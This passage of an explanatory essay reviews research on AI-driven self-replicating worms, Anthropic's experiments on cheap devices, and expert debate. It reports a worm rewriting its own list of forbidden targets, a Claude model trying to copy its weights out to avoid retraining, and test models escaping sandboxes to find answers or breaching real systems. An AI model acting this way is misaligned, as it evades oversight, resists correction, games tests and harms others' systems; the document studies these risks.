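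The researchers released the worm into a sealed network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers, set up to resemble those of a business. They did this 15 times and let it run for seven days each time. On average it:

- found the weakness in 31.3 machines
- took full control of 23.1
- placed a working copy on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network

Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The paper also reports that the worm took control of 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is for 23.1 of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had found. Out of all 33 machines, the share is 70 per cent.

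Only 44 per cent of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and in two-thirds of the failures the model had chosen a sensible method but written faulty code. Other copies of the worm made up for this by retrying the difficult machines. Four independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.56⁴). Real attempts are not independent, because some machines are harder to take over than others, which helps to explain why about ten machines in each run were never taken over.

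The most worrying result concerns three test machines with weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. When given the published warnings, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft had released a fix, and a worm that can use a warning within days would leave defenders much less time.

The test favoured the worm in several ways. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran software to detect or block an intruder. In the main runs, the copies ran their queries on the researchers' shared pool of processors. In a separate test with real processors attached, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm spread slowly, infecting twenty machines in a week, whereas Slammer infected 75,000 in ten minutes. The number of infected machines grew roughly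 linearly at first instead of doubling.

The researchers did not instruct the worm to hide or improve itself, but it sometimes changed its own code. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, the worm found a list in its own code of addresses it was not allowed to attack, and rewrote the list without prompting. A program that can edit itself may also delete a stop command like the one in the Xerox worms. Guan and colleagues therefore enforced their limits from outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them.

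### Anthropic's television boxes

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked whether such a worm could do without powerful computers altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three experiments:

1. The researchers connected 15 cheap Android television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a model of 26 billion weights across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one.
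2. A model of nine billion weights managed to set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware.
3. In a network of eight simulated Android devices, a model called GLM-5.2 moved from device to device and started a model on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

In the third experiment, GLM-5.2 installed a model of eight billion weights, about a hundredth of its size, instead of copying itself. It has 744 billion weights, far too many for the devices, so it ran on a separate server. None of the smaller models Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without it, even when they could ask a larger model for help. GLM-5.2 was like the machine tools von Neumann had begun with, which make only things simpler than themselves, and the small models it installed could not have continued the replication on their own.

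The devices also had no password protection, so they were easy to break into. The television boxes generated only 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token plan would take 43 minutes to write. Some news reports obscured these details by saying that the worm copied itself.

Anthropic estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Moravec had extrapolated hardware trends in a similar way and was fairly accurate, but Tippett's extrapolation for viruses was badly wrong. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* adds that the company expected infections to double over days and had not yet seen a complete replicator outside the laboratory. If the number doubled every three days, one infected device would become two million in about two months. Two million is roughly the peak size of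 Kimwolf, the network of hijacked devices that Anthropic used as its model. Defenders would have far longer to react than they had with Slammer, but many cheap devices are never patched, and there would be no central computer to switch off.

Security experts mostly accepted that small models might soon copy themselves but disagreed about how much it would matter. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", he remarks in the Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. The month before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that within a year AI might hijack "the entire internet", but a test on eight unprotected simulated devices is very weak evidence for that.

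Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, raised a more technical objection in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* He said the study did not show full propagation, because a worm copies all of itself, whereas part of this model was elsewhere. In 2016, criminals assembled huge networks of cameras and routers, but people had to adapt the software to each kind of device. Bailey thinks AI might do that work and so change the economics of attacks, without doing anything new. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, told Scripps News that the risk was not new but that AI could bring "unprecedented speed and scale".

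Anthropic had a commercial interest, as Schwartau and the Defense Science Board's authors had in the 1990s. It filed to sell shares to the public soon after the study. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), the news agency AFP reports that influential people in the White House and Silicon Valley accused Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to bring in rules that would hold back smaller rivals. But Anthropic proposed modest defences. It wanted Internet providers to warn customers whose devices were infected and limit their access, and it pointed to Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords. Outsiders could also criticise the numbers from the experiments, which they could not do with the secret parts of Eligible Receiver.

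### Obeying an instruction and acting on one's own

In all three projects, people told the model to spread. Air and colleagues distinguish between a model's ability to copy itself and its tendency to try unasked. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although models' success rate on its replication tasks rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

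Researchers have provoked AI models into trying to copy themselves. In one experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained a version of Claude on documents which said that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights to an outside computer in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the setting, compared with 0.5 per cent without the threat of retraining. The experiment shows that this behaviour can appear under pressure, but the researchers supplied both the pressure and the opportunity, and the results do not show that the model had a lasting wish to survive.

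In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued on theoretical grounds that a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to protect and copy itself, even if nobody gave it that aim. The system is more likely to reach its goal if nobody switches it off and if it controls more resources. Warwick had made a similar argument about machines that resist being switched off. The argument is becoming more relevant as AI companies train models to work on longer and longer tasks. However, the same training can also reward a model for accepting interruption, and the tendency to protect and copy itself may be weak or absent in a particular system even if it would be useful in theory.

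In the incidents of 2026, AI models pursued assigned tasks by means that nobody had authorised, so they were neither fully obedient nor independent. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without Internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. The models therefore took real computers for simulated ones, the reverse of the error at NORAD in 1979, when officers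 took a simulation for a real attack.

The July escape and similar later reports brought international pressure to regulate AI more closely, according to ETV Bharat, but the Trump administration resisted and urged the industry to regulate itself.

The models in these incidents were trying to finish a task, not to multiply. But a model that breaks out to find test answers could also copy itself if a copy would help, so the distinction between ability and initiative may be less reassuring than it seems. Companies have nonetheless given replication less weight in their own rules. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards. As Air and colleagues recount, the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. There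 is a case for these changes, since a copy does no harm merely by existing and companies can limit hacking instead. But the timing is awkward, because Anthropic removed replication from its thresholds in the same year that models first managed it from end to end.
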